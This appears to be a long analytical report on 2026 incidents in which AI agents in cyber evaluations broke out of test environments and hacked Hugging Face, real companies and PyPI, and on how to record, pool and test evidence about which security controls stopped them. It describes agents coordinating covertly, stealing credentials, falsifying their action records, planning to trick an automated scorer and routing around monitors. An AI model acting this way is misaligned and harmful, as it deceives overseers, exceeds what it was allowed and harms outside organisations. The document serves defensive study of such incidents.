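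The agents logged in to the internal database six minutes after taking full control of a machine, using a password they had found in a worker's settings. They never got into the main production database, which accepted connections only over a private link and from listed addresses. Comparing the two gives only weak evidence for any one control, because the databases differed in more than one and the agents tried the production database only twice. A timeout is also weaker evidence than a logged refusal, because it can happen for reasons unrelated to the address list.

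The case also does not show whether a read-only credential would have stopped the agents from changing data. According to Delinea, Hugging Face checked the internal database's audit log and found that the agents had written nothing. But the published accounts do not establish whether the password allowed writing or whether any agent tried to write.

### Did access rules deny the cloud changes?

Defenders are more likely to quote this row than any other, since it appears to show ordinary permissions stopping an agent completely. Delinea and Anzenna both conclude from Hugging Face's timeline that the policy on the machines' cloud role denied every call that would have changed something. Intelliway makes the weaker claim that no such call completed.

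The difference matters because the agents ran their destructive calls only as simulations. A simulated call never completes, so Intelliway's version would be true even if Hugging Face had no access rules. The stronger version is evidence about the rules, because Amazon's cloud, which Hugging Face was using, still checks permissions on a simulated request and refuses it if the caller lacks the right. If the rules denied the simulations, they would have denied the real calls too.

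"Denied" is therefore a reasonable entry, but it doesn't mean that damage was averted, because the agents were finding out what they could do and had not tried to destroy anything. Neither Delinea nor Anzenna gives the number of calls, so "every" could mean a handful or hundreds.

### The shared credential and the VPN

Hugging Face ran an internal connector to its server clusters, using a single credential that was shared across clusters and had full administrator rights. The agents had those rights on two clusters within one second, according to Delinea, which quotes Hugging Face as saying "we had wrongly provisioned that broker". The row is marked "misconfigured" because of that admission. OpenAI says the agents used the credential to list about 54 destinations. The credential would have crossed the boundaries between clusters however well Hugging Face had separated them.

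The VPN also worked, but it let in anyone with a key. The agents used a stolen key that was meant for automated build systems and gave access to the networks those systems used. Delinea counts 181 enrolments with it, mostly from machines outside the company. Whether the VPN was misconfigured or bypassed depends on Hugging Face's written policy on such machines, which is not public. According to OpenAI, network restrictions had protected some of the data in Hugging Face's code repositories until the agents joined the VPN, so network segmentation did hold for a while.

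It is hard to say how long the boundary held, because Hugging Face's and OpenAI's records differ. Intelliway, following Hugging Face, dates the enrolment of outside machines from 01:03 UTC on 12 July, while OpenAI's list of events puts it at 22:59 that day. Using OpenAI's end time would make the boundary appear to have held for almost 22 hours longer. Delays should be calculated from one company's logs unless the two sets have first been reconciled.

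### The code change that nobody merged

On 13 July agents used a stolen key to alter a private code repository and open a draft pull request, a proposal to change the main code. OpenAI reports that this set off an automated build, which sent a signal over the network, and that the request was later closed without being merged. Delinea reports that execution policies blocked the attempt to compromise the build system. Both accounts can be right if the build sent a harmless signal and the policies blocked a more dangerous script.

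OpenAI does not identify who closed the request or report that any agent tried to merge it. The agents may only have wanted the build to run, so the lack of a merge isn't clear evidence that code review stopped them.

The accounts are also hard to reconcile on what changed. According to noze, Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches, whereas OpenAI describes a branch that somebody later deleted. The review may have covered only what remained in the repositories, which would not include a deleted branch.

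### How long did the July repair hold?

By 5 July OpenAI's responders knew that agents had taken over the package service. The responders took it offline, removed the shared credential from new workloads, blocked the flawed functions and restricted the kinds of requests agents could send. A rebuilt service went online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July.

At 12:56 on 6 July, three requests for outside addresses failed. The first recorded success came 35 hours and 10 minutes later, at 00:06 on 8 July. The repair withstood attack for less time than that, because OpenAI resumed its cyber tests only on 7 July. It may have lasted anywhere from minutes to about 24 hours against them, depending on what time that day they resumed. Wijk and colleagues do not narrow this range, since they date the start of the relevant runs to 7 July in one place and 8 July in another.

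It is also unclear when to start timing, because OpenAI does not identify who sent the three failed requests. They may have come from agents doing other work or from engineers checking the repair. If engineers sent them, the requests were a test of the control, and the first hostile encounter came later.

The measured delay should include only the hours when an attacker was present, and ideally should also account for the number of attackers. Wijk and colleagues put the number of agents launched in these experiments in the tens of thousands. Delaying that many agents for ten hours would be a far better performance than delaying one agent for the same time.

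The repair also affected activities differently. The table gives the first recorded success for each activity, with the shortest and longest times the resumed tests could have taken.

| Activity | First recorded success after the repair | Time since tests resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching outside addresses | 8 July, 00:06 UTC | 6 minutes to 24 hours |
| Exchanging messages in the package service | 8 July, 16:01 UTC | 16 to 40 hours |
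| Gaining administrator rights over the service | 13 July, 08:46 UTC | 5 days 9 hours to 6 days 9 hours |

Removing the shared credential did not end the messages, because agents could leave them with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. Administrator rights were much harder to regain. Attempts to get them failed after 16:03 UTC on 9 July, until the agents succeeded through a different unknown flaw. Recording the repair as a single result would count it as a failure, even though it blocked administrator access for days.

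### Three alerts, and what people did about them

OpenAI's first formal alert came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool detected scanning of the research network. The agents had gained administrator rights over the package service less than 28 hours earlier, at 20:15 UTC on 26 June. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other systems. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run. Two days later the agents were running their own code on the service.

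Detection worked on 27 June, and the failure was in the decision that followed the alert. A better sensor would not have helped that day, but a rule requiring someone to stop a run when agents leave their assigned environment might have. OpenAI acknowledges that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that the message board existed or why it mattered. An internal team had noticed messages and unauthorized internet access as early as the end of May.

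The second alert came on 5 July, after the agents had used the package service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. Responders found the takeover while restoring the service. They acted quickly this time and had the rebuilt service running less than five and a half hours after opening a security incident. But they hadn't dealt with the agents' behaviour, and the tests resumed the next day.

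Detection then failed. OpenAI describes no alert between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and 12:03 UTC on 19 July, almost eleven and a half days that include the whole attack on Hugging Face. The 12:03 alert, the third, concerned unusual use of accounts linked to the package service. While responders investigated, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of an underlying machine. At 17:34 an agent captured the flag that showed it had completed its assigned task. Responders began stopping the runs three minutes later, about five and a half hours after the alert.

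If the alert and the flag belong to the same run, the ledger's entry is "detected without response", even though the responders shut everything down. Besides stopping the runs, they also had to remove an administrator account that an agent had created that afternoon, which remained until 00:55 the next morning.

The 19 July alert did not reveal the attack on Hugging Face either. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reviewed OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

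Hugging Face's monitoring combined weak signals from several systems into what the company called "a coherent attack signal", but it rated the alert too low and did not notify the on-call team. The agents attacked over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The published accounts do not give the time of the first signal, so the time to detection is unknown.

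Summaries of the intrusion disagree about what failed. noze blames a failure to correlate the signals, while Delinea and Anzenna, which quote Hugging Face, report that correlation worked and escalation failed. Hugging Face's first disclosure supports them, since it credits correlation with uncovering the intrusion. A company that relied on noze's account might buy a correlation tool when it needed a better rule for when to page staff.

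### Did the attack reach its objective?

Whether the attack counts as stopped depends on its objective, and the sources disagree about both the objective and the result. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks and "successfully completed" their objectives. Intelliway concludes that the original objective failed because the agents accessed only five benchmark datasets. But according to noze, those datasets contained solutions to the challenges, so if the agents were looking for solutions, they had found some.

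Wijk and colleagues instead concluded from the agents' reasoning that many agents already believed their tasks were impossible and had worked out how to produce the required answers. These agents hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could trick it into accepting those answers. By that standard, the attack mostly failed because the agents found little that helped, not because a security control stopped them.

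The drop in activity on 12 July, when Hugging Face recorded about half as many actions as on the day before, is similarly poor evidence that its defences worked. Wijk and colleagues found that many agents' runs had ended by that morning, including those of all the main coordinators they had identified, and they do not know why. Hugging Face's controls faced a weaker attacker from then on, which made it easier for any of them to last until 13 July.

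It is safest for a ledger to record several objectives separately. The agents gained administrative access to server clusters, copied private code and obtained some benchmark solutions. They did not get into the main production database or ship a change to Hugging Face's software.

### What outsiders have checked

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their investigation is the main outside check on OpenAI's account. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Of 533 agents active on the board while the attack was accelerating, over 90 percent quickly took part. They also found falsified entries in about 7 percent of transcripts, all of them small in scale.

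The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their work covered mainly 7 to 13 July and left out the June alert, most of the repair and the events of 19 July. OpenAI supplied the data and could redact non-public information, but the investigators say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. The roughly 1,300 transcripts were all extremely long, so Wijk and colleagues delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders, and that this influenced their drafting.

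They did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and checking its claims was outside their remit. Their work confirms that agents coordinated, attacked and broke out of their isolation, but not that a particular OpenAI control blocked a particular action at a given time.

Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, by a group of outside researchers, provided further corroboration in September. The researchers recovered over 80,000 pieces of attack code that the agents had left behind public web links, and Hugging Face confirmed that the material matched its own findings. This evidence is valuable because it did not come through either company. But attack code shows what an agent tried to do and usually not how a control responded, so it supports the "action" column of a ledger much better than the "outcome" column.

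The four OpenAI rows in the table therefore rely on OpenAI's account of how the control responded, although CrowdStrike, a security company that OpenAI engaged, helped validate its key findings. OpenAI is also the only source for the refusal of wider cluster listings, though the control was Hugging Face's. The evidence on the address list, the cloud changes, the two databases and the blocked build script comes from Hugging Face. Both companies' accounts support the rows on the barrier around machine credentials, the rule on containers, the shared connector credential and the VPN, although the count of 11 machines comes only from Hugging Face. In all four of these rows, the control was absent or failed to keep the agents out. Both companies published embarrassing details, which makes their accounts more credible, but every row in which a control simply held depends on one company's account.

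### Would OpenAI's other safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI argues that the agents ran without protections that its customers' agents have, and that these protections, or newer monitoring, would have caught the activity. Its evidence varies in strength.

OpenAI says its production classifiers, which detect and block dangerous cyber requests, would have flagged the models' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. That is easy to believe, because ExploitGym is a hacking test. A classifier that flags all hacking would have flagged the permitted work as well as the breakout, and OpenAI had turned the classifiers off so that the test could run. The claim is relevant to customers trying to misuse a released model, but it doesn't help a laboratory measure dangerous abilities safely.

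The second claim is about the instructions and software that surround a model in OpenAI's products. After the incident, the company built a test of how readily models compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate "can drop over 100x" with the production set-up. The report refers to the ChatGPT set-up in one passage and the Codex set-up in another, calls the experiments preliminary and does not give the underlying counts. A hundredfold reduction would still be impressive. As a rough estimate, it would cut the 700 attacking agents to seven. The real number might be lower, since most agents joined after finding others already at work, but seven agents that share discoveries could still do a lot of harm.

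OpenAI also ran its auto-review system, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, on records from the incident. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested, but the report doesn't give the number of records or how often the system objects to harmless work. Replaying old actions can estimate what share of them the system would block, but not how often it would stop an intrusion, because a live agent would respond to a refusal by looking for a way around it.

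OpenAI's boldest claim is that its current system for monitoring the models' written reasoning would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Independent findings by Wijk and colleagues support part of this claim. Agents were often explicit in their reasoning about what they were doing and seemed uninterested in disguising it, even while they tampered with the record of their actions, so a monitor would have had plenty of evidence to read. OpenAI also states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its monitors and graders see. This could be consistent with the 7 percent figure if the investigators' transcripts and those logs are different records, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it.

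The weak point is the step between alerting staff and stopping the run. On 27 June OpenAI's staff received an alert, understood much of what was happening and let the run continue. Under the new procedure, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If they follow it, a day's warning is ample. Whether they follow it depends heavily on the number of false alarms, which OpenAI does not report. The company also already knew about the incident when it improved its detection of this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would run the monitor on new incidents mixed into ordinary work, with responders who do not know which alerts are real.

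## Combining evidence from many incidents

One intrusion can show that a control blocked an agent once. An analyst needs ledgers from many intrusions to find out how often the control works. Several organisations besides Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed agent intrusions in 2026, but adding all the cases together would give much weaker evidence than one would expect from the number of recorded actions, because the cases overlap and some kinds of attack are disclosed far more often than others.

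### How to pool ledgers

Analysts should calculate a control's block rate within each intrusion, then average those rates and report how many intrusions went into the average. If they pool all the attempts instead, the intrusion with the most attempts can dominate the result. Suppose a firewall rule blocks 990 of 1,000 attempts in one intrusion and neither of the two attempts in each of four others. The pooled block rate is 990 out of 1,008, or 98 percent. The average of the five separate rates is 20 percent, which is a better guide to how the rule will perform in the next intrusion.

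Rows from the same intrusion also resemble one another, because they share an agent, a network and a set of configurations. Survey statisticians correct for this with an effective sample size:

effective rows = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of rows, m is the number per intrusion, and ρ measures how similar the outcomes within one intrusion are, from 0 (no more similar than outcomes from different intrusions) to 1 (identical). If five intrusions supply 20 rows each and ρ is 0.5, the 100 rows carry about as much information as 10 independent ones.

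Intrusions can be linked to one another too, as the main cases of 2026 show.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes the 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took in 10 of 122 test runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21 percent) and 1 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3 percent). But the ten runs are not independent observations, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, which left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used.

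Code review by people is the one control that clearly stopped an agent. An agent proposed a malicious change to an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it, and a maintainer rejected it. A suspicious member of the public opened the code in an isolated environment, which limited the harm. A single rejection doesn't show that review is reliable, because reviewers who catch only 5 percent of such changes would still have a one in twenty chance of catching this one. Reviewers have failed elsewhere. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how IBM testers attacked a coding assistant and found that the person approving its work could miss malicious instructions entirely.

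AISI says the intact sandbox helped limit the damage. No agent tried to break out of it, so its entry in a ledger would be "never reached".

AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began on 25 July. The alert was triggered by an agent using an anonymity network to get around some of GitHub's network restrictions. The restrictions did not stop the agent, but they led it to use a workaround that a different control detected. Staff then ended every run within an hour.

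AISI says the test lacked fine-grained limits on network access, which AISI already used in all its other evaluations, and monitoring designed to watch a test as it runs. It had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking requests. Willison called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" in those conditions. The case shows what agents did without these controls, but not that the controls would have stopped them. For example, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons, nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online, and an obvious remedy is to tell them. But the test cannot show whether the agents would have obeyed.

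### Claude models on real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) came out nine days after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. Anthropic had searched 141,006 test runs for signs that Claude had reached the internet, and found that Claude had entered three organisations' systems. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environments.

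The organisations Claude entered lacked basic controls, such as strong passwords and authentication on exposed services. In one incident Claude scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Anthropic has described that company's security weaknesses. Some of the other targets may have blocked Claude, and a record of those failed attempts would be better evidence of which controls work than the one successful break-in, but no such record is public.

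In another incident, an agent tried to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python software. PyPI's sign-up checks held the agent up until it satisfied them, so they count as "delayed". PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, which limited its spread but came too late to prevent a theft. By then 15 real systems had run the package, including one at a security company, whose credentials the agent stole and used.

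In the remaining incident, four runs attacked a real company that shared its name with the exercise's fictional target, and none stopped after recognising that the company was real. The agent that scanned 9,000 targets did stop once it concluded that its target was real. No control made it stop, and its restraint may not be dependable, because when Anthropic later re-ran the model from points in the same transcript, it continued attacking on most attempts.

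The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026. The first search had missed it, and Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. All four incidents happened in environments from the same supplier, with the same kind of misconfiguration, so as evidence about whether network isolation works, they are closer to one failure than to four independent ones.

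Anthropic also tested whether its monitoring would have caught the incidents. Its new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the filters on a released model would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The system that checks risky actions in its coding product would have blocked two of them. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning after the fact missed the PyPI incident, because the agent's reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. That failure is relevant to OpenAI's similar claim about its own reasoning monitor. The successes are harder to weigh, since there were only three incidents and Anthropic already knew about them.

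The AISI and Anthropic cases also show that rates from different sources can be hard to combine. Agents went out of bounds in about one in 12 of AISI's runs, and broke into real systems in about one in 23,500 of the runs in Anthropic's first search. This almost 2,000-fold difference doesn't show that Anthropic's controls were better, because the two rates measure different things. AISI counted attempts, whereas Anthropic counted break-ins. Every AISI run also had internet access, while Anthropic's total includes all the runs in which it thought access was possible.

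### Attacks from outside the laboratories

The agents in these tests were meant to hack systems other than the ones they reached, but attackers have also used agents against organisations on purpose. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists the 2025 espionage campaign as GTG-1002 and attributes it to a group reportedly linked to the Chinese state. Anthropic's report on that campaign said the attackers had about thirty targets and succeeded at a small number of them. It did not explain what stopped the agent at the rest. One obstacle it named was the model's tendency to overstate its findings, for example by claiming to have credentials that did not work. Some of the attacks may therefore have failed for reasons unrelated to the targets' security.

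Criminals have left better evidence of failed attempts. In February 2026, Amazon's threat intelligence team described a Russian-speaking criminal who used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries. A person ran the campaign with heavy AI assistance, so it was only partly an agent intrusion. The devices' management pages were open to the internet and required only a password. Amazon also obtained some of the attacker's notes, which record failures against well-protected targets. After these failures, the attacker moved on to easier targets.

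| Case | Controls that blocked | Controls that slowed or reported | Controls missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | Human code review | General security monitoring, up to three days late | Fine-grained network limits, live monitoring, model filters |
| Anthropic's tests | None named | PyPI's sign-up checks and package removal | Isolation from the internet, live monitoring, strong passwords, authentication |
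| GTG-1002 espionage | None named | None named | None named |
| Firewall campaign | Hardened systems, in general terms | None named | Multi-factor authentication, closed management pages |

The right-hand column has by far the most entries. Investigators look for what went wrong, so they name missing controls but seldom mention those that blocked an agent.

### Why the published cases mislead

Successful intrusions are much more newsworthy than blocked ones. Suppose agents attack 100 companies that all use the same control, and it stops 80 of the attacks. If half of the 20 successes become public but only one in 20 of the blocked attacks does, readers see 10 successes and 4 failures. The control appears to stop 29 percent of attacks. In general,

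published odds of stopping = true odds × (share of blocked attacks published ÷ share of successes published)

where the odds are attacks stopped divided by attacks that succeeded. Nobody knows the two shares for agent intrusions, but an analyst can try several values. The same 14 published cases imply a true stop rate of 29 percent if both kinds of attack are equally likely to come out, 44 percent if successes are twice as likely, and 80 percent if they are ten times as likely. If a conclusion holds only for one of these values, it is really a guess about publicity.

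Published incidents can also make controls look more effective than they are, because security vendors like to publish attacks that their products blocked, and victims cannot publish successful attacks they never noticed. For example, neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had detected Claude's activity.

Victims also differ in what they log. Suppose two companies have identical firewalls, each of which refuses 90 of 100 attempts. One company logs everything and the other logs only the connections it accepts. Their combined logs contain 90 refusals and 20 accepted connections, which gives a block rate of 82 percent when the true rate is 90 percent. An analyst can avoid this error by using only companies that log both outcomes, but the sample will then consist mostly of well-run companies.

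It is also hard to separate the effects of individual controls, because well-run companies tend to have several strong ones. Suppose 40 companies face similar agents. Eighteen have both multi-factor authentication and network segmentation, 18 have neither, and four have just one. Intrusions succeed at 3 of the 18 companies with both controls and 12 of the 18 with neither. The combination looks valuable, but only the four companies with one control provide evidence for separating the effects of the two. Better staff or faster patching may also explain some or all of the difference between the two larger groups.

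Missing controls also come in groups. In a second product, Eykholt and colleagues found a container with weak isolation, no limits on outbound connections and sensitive files within reach. An intrusion there would count as a case where each of these controls was missing, without showing which one mattered. Human testers ran these tests on two products, but most security teams will recognize the pattern.

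### What studies of human attackers add

Researchers have studied controls against human attackers for much longer, so that evidence may offer better numbers. In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024), Daniel Woods and Sezaneh Seymour reviewed studies of how well security controls work. Reducing the number of systems exposed to the internet was consistently the most effective measure, followed by prompt patching. Multi-factor authentication protected individual accounts well, but uneven deployment weakened its effect across whole organisations. Woods and Seymour concluded that how a company implements a control matters more than whether it has one.

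Insurers' data point in a similar direction. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that applied secure configurations automatically were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than those that did not. This is a correlation, with all the problems of the example of the 40 imaginary companies. Clients also fill in the questionnaires themselves and may overrate their own security.

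The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a different kind of evidence, because its assessors attack organisations with permission and record what works. In its analysis of 143 assessments from the 2023 fiscal year, logging in with valid accounts made up 41 percent of the successful attempts to get in. This is a share of successes, though people often quote such figures as success rates. If assessors try valid accounts everywhere and a rarer technique only twice, the rarer technique will have a small share even if it works both times.

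The finding about implementation almost certainly applies to agents too. Hugging Face had a VPN and access rules, and the outcome depended on which keys and accounts they accepted. The case for exposing fewer systems probably also applies, since agents in the Anthropic and firewall cases got in through exposed services with weak authentication. Patching should still help, but a monthly schedule that was adequate against people may be too slow for agents that can exploit new flaws within hours. Multi-factor authentication is relevant only where an agent logs in as a person, so it does little against an agent that steals a machine's token.

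The assumption most likely to fail is that attackers go elsewhere when a target is difficult. In insurance data, companies with good controls may have fewer claims partly because criminals attack other companies instead, and that benefit shrinks if agents make it easy to attack everyone. The firewall campaign suggests that criminals using AI still prefer easy targets. But an agent that believes the answer to its task is at a particular organisation has no reason to switch to another, and AISI's agent persisted against one mistaken target for more than a day. Insurance data also leave out intrusions that cause no insured loss, probably including most of those that began in laboratory tests.

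CISA's assessments avoid the first problem because the assessors cannot choose an easier victim. But their time is limited, so a control that holds throughout an assessment might still fail against an agent that can keep trying for months.

Nobody has yet produced a comparable body of evidence for agents. Siddik's July 2026 review maps seven families of defence against five kinds of weakness, but Siddik states that the map does not rank the defences by effectiveness. Only one family, the use of language models to attack other models in testing, has direct evidence of prevention. Sandboxing, privilege separation and AI-assisted detection have none. One person assigned all the labels, so they are best read as a guide to the literature. Siddik also examined the first disclosures from OpenAI, Hugging Face and Anthropic and concluded that none of them measures how well any single control worked.

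### A minimum shared reporting form

Better evidence would have to include attacks that failed. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) point out in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that aviation, healthcare and other safety-critical industries already collect reports of near misses as well as accidents. They identify the information that investigators of agent incidents need, including activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools. They also distinguish what belongs in a report from what developers should keep and hand over on request. The form below follows that division. It is short enough for a busy security team to complete, and the organisation keeps the full ledger.

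| Field | What the organisation reports |
|---|---|
| Incident reference | A shared number, so that reports from the victim and the agent's operator count as one case |
| Kind of intrusion | Outside attacker, deployed agent or test, and the evidence that an agent was involved |
| Agent | The model, if known, and which of its safeguards were on |
| Objective and result | What the agent was after, whether it got it, and how certain this is |
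| Controls met | For each type of control, the ledger outcome, the number of attempts and the number of distinct approaches |
| Controls not met | Controls that were in place but never reached |
| Logging gaps | Which refusals or successes the logs would have missed |
| Discovery | Who noticed, and how long after the first unauthorised action |
| Status | Preliminary or confirmed, the date of the last revision, and whether the organisation left out anything important |

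The status field is there because early accounts of incidents change. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed.

Large organisations refuse so many automated attempts that they cannot report them all. They could instead report every attack that got past at least one control, plus a random 1 in 100 of the attacks that the first control refused. Suppose a company reports six attacks that got past the first control, two of which reached their objective, and three sampled refusals. Each sampled refusal stands for 100, so the company faced an estimated 306 attacks and stopped 304 of them, or 99 percent. Without the sample, its stop rate would appear to be 67 percent. Three sampled cases give only a rough estimate. The true number of refusals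 could plausibly be anywhere between about 60 and 900, but even 60 would give a stop rate of 97 percent.

It is harder to tell whether a refused attempt came from an agent. Siddik notes that researchers have not established when logs are enough to tell an agent from a skilled person. Attempts refused early leave the least evidence, so many reports would have to list the source as "unknown".

Someone also has to check the entries. OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that describes the agents in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents as evading containment. Anthropic says its models used an open path and did not deliberately try to escape. An analyst relying on that summary would record the isolation as "bypassed" when it was misconfigured or absent. MIT's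 *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with two expert reviewers to see whether models can classify incident reports as consistently as people. A shared database of control outcomes would need a similar test before models were used to fill in its entries.

### Confidentiality, liability and attackers

Confidentiality is the easiest objection to meet. Anthropic published its accounts without naming the victims, and a trusted body could go further by receiving the forms privately and releasing only totals. If only two or three companies use a control, even the totals could identify them, so the body should withhold the totals for that control. Findings can still be useful after some redaction if readers know about it. Wijk and colleagues stated whether OpenAI's redactions had removed anything important to their conclusions,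 and the form's last field is for the same kind of statement.

Legal exposure is a much stronger reason to keep quiet, because a company that reports an incident nobody else has noticed may be providing evidence for a lawsuit against itself. After OpenAI's disclosure, Senator Josh Hawley wrote to the company about a planned Senate investigation and, according to IAPP, asked it 16 questions. Rep. Lieu's office argued in an August article that a human who did what OpenAI's models did would have committed a felony. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* also raises questions of liability and disclosure standards.

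US aviation deals with this by removing names from voluntary reports and limiting how regulators can use them for punishment. Those protections do not cover accidents or crimes. A similar scheme for AI agent incidents would therefore work best for near misses and might exclude the most serious intrusions, which would need compulsory reporting or separate legal protection.

Attackers could also use the pooled results, mainly to learn which types of control tend to fail. They already know which controls blocked their own agents, but the results would show them what happened to other attackers' agents. Even so, control types and outcomes are far less useful to an attacker than methods, product versions or the names of companies with a missing control, and the form collects none of these. Publishing after a delay would reduce the risk further. On balance, the form seems worth the risk, because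 defenders currently choose controls with almost no information about blocked attacks.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to systematically log cases in which agents act against people's intentions, and independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents by May 2026, which its *Progress Report* (2026) says came from public documents, private reports by companies and cheating in METR's own tests. They include fabricated results as well as escapes from test environments, so 44 is not a count of intrusions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* warns that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe cases.

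METR grades each incident by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, so a near miss can receive a high grade even if it did no damage. This way of grading would suit the shared form well. But METR mainly wants to learn why models misbehave, and it wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, interview staff and search training data, which could take months. The form would be much quicker to complete. It would also collect answers from victims as well as AI companies, since only the victims' logs show what most of the controls did.

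## Testing permissions, credentials and network boundaries one at a time

Defenders can test a control without waiting for an intrusion by attempting the action it should block. The tests below are mostly simple, but many can pass for the wrong reason, so the table lists both the pass condition and the false pass to watch for.

| Control | Property it should guarantee | Action it should refuse or report | Expected log entry | Pass condition | Usual false pass |
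|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | An identity can do only what its task needs | A call the task does not need | Identity, action and the rule that refused it | Unneeded calls fail and needed calls work | The tester checks only direct permissions |
| Read-only credential | The holder cannot change data | A harmless write through each interface | Refused write and credential used | Every write fails and the data stays the same | The tester tries only one interface |
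| Expiry | Access ends at the deadline | A request just after the deadline | Refusal, with expiry as the reason | New sign-ins fail and open sessions end | The tester checks only new sign-ins |
| Revocation | Access ends soon after responders withdraw it | A request from a session that was already open | Times of the revocation and of later refusals | The last accepted request falls within the promised time | The agent has stopped, but its token still works |
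| Separate credentials | One agent cannot act as another | Agent B presents agent A's token | Token's owner and the machine presenting it | The token fails for B, and revoking it leaves B's own access intact | Two account names share one secret |
| Segmentation | One segment cannot read from or control another except as approved | Direct and indirect attempts to cross | Refusal at the boundary or at the service in between | No attempt crosses | The tester tries only direct connections |
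| Egress control | Data leaves only for approved destinations | Sending a harmless marker to the tester's own outside machine | Source, destination and refusal | The marker never arrives | The tester tries only direct connections |
| Access to a deployed agent | The agent works only for authorised users | A harmless request from someone not on the list | User and refusal | No reply and no tool use | The model declines, but only because of how the tester worded the request |
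| Decoy credential | Any use alerts a responder | A sign-in with the decoy | Alert naming the source machine | A responder gets the alert in time and the decoy opens nothing | The alert fires but reaches nobody |

A refusal is weak evidence that a control works unless the same action succeeds when it is allowed. If a tester tries to write to a database with a read-only credential and gets an error, the database may have refused the write or may have been offline. The tester should make the same write with a credential that allows it, just before and just after. If both writes succeed and the one in between fails, the credential explains the difference.

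To test a database's permissions, the tester should use a machine that the firewall allows to connect. To learn how the firewall and the permissions work together, the tester needs to run a separate test, switching each of them on and off.

A fixed rule needs only one trial per configuration, but a control that relies on a language model needs several because it can give different verdicts on the same input. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested five systems that use a model to decide which calls an agent may make. In repeated tests with identical input, the systems gave the same verdict on only 91 to 98 percent of the calls.

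### Permissions granted and permissions used

The usual first test of least privilege compares the permissions an identity holds with those it uses, and the gap is often large. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which identities used only 1 percent of their permissions, and another study in which 99.8 percent of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more permissions than they needed. In the paper's own example, a user asks a coding assistant to summarise the open issues in one repository, which takes two read-only tools. An older type of GitHub token gives the assistant roughly 40 tools for every repository the user can access, and 16 of those tools can make changes.

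Usage records can overstate or understate which permissions are needed. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, reports when each identity last used its permissions, and its documentation describes the limits of these reports. The report on services counts every attempt, including those that AWS denied, so an intruder who tries every service can make unused permissions look necessary. The more detailed report on individual actions omits operations on the data itself and the permission to hand a role to a service, which can be a step towards acting as another identity. Neither report covers access granted by a resource's own policy. Because of these omissions, a permission in regular use may be missing from the reports.

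An agent may also use a permission that it does not need. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave 11 models a choice between weaker and stronger tools in 544 scenarios, after checking that the weaker tools could do the job. Parkinson and colleagues report that six of the models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30 percent of cases. If a defender sets permissions based on what such an agent uses, the agent will keep permissions it does not need.

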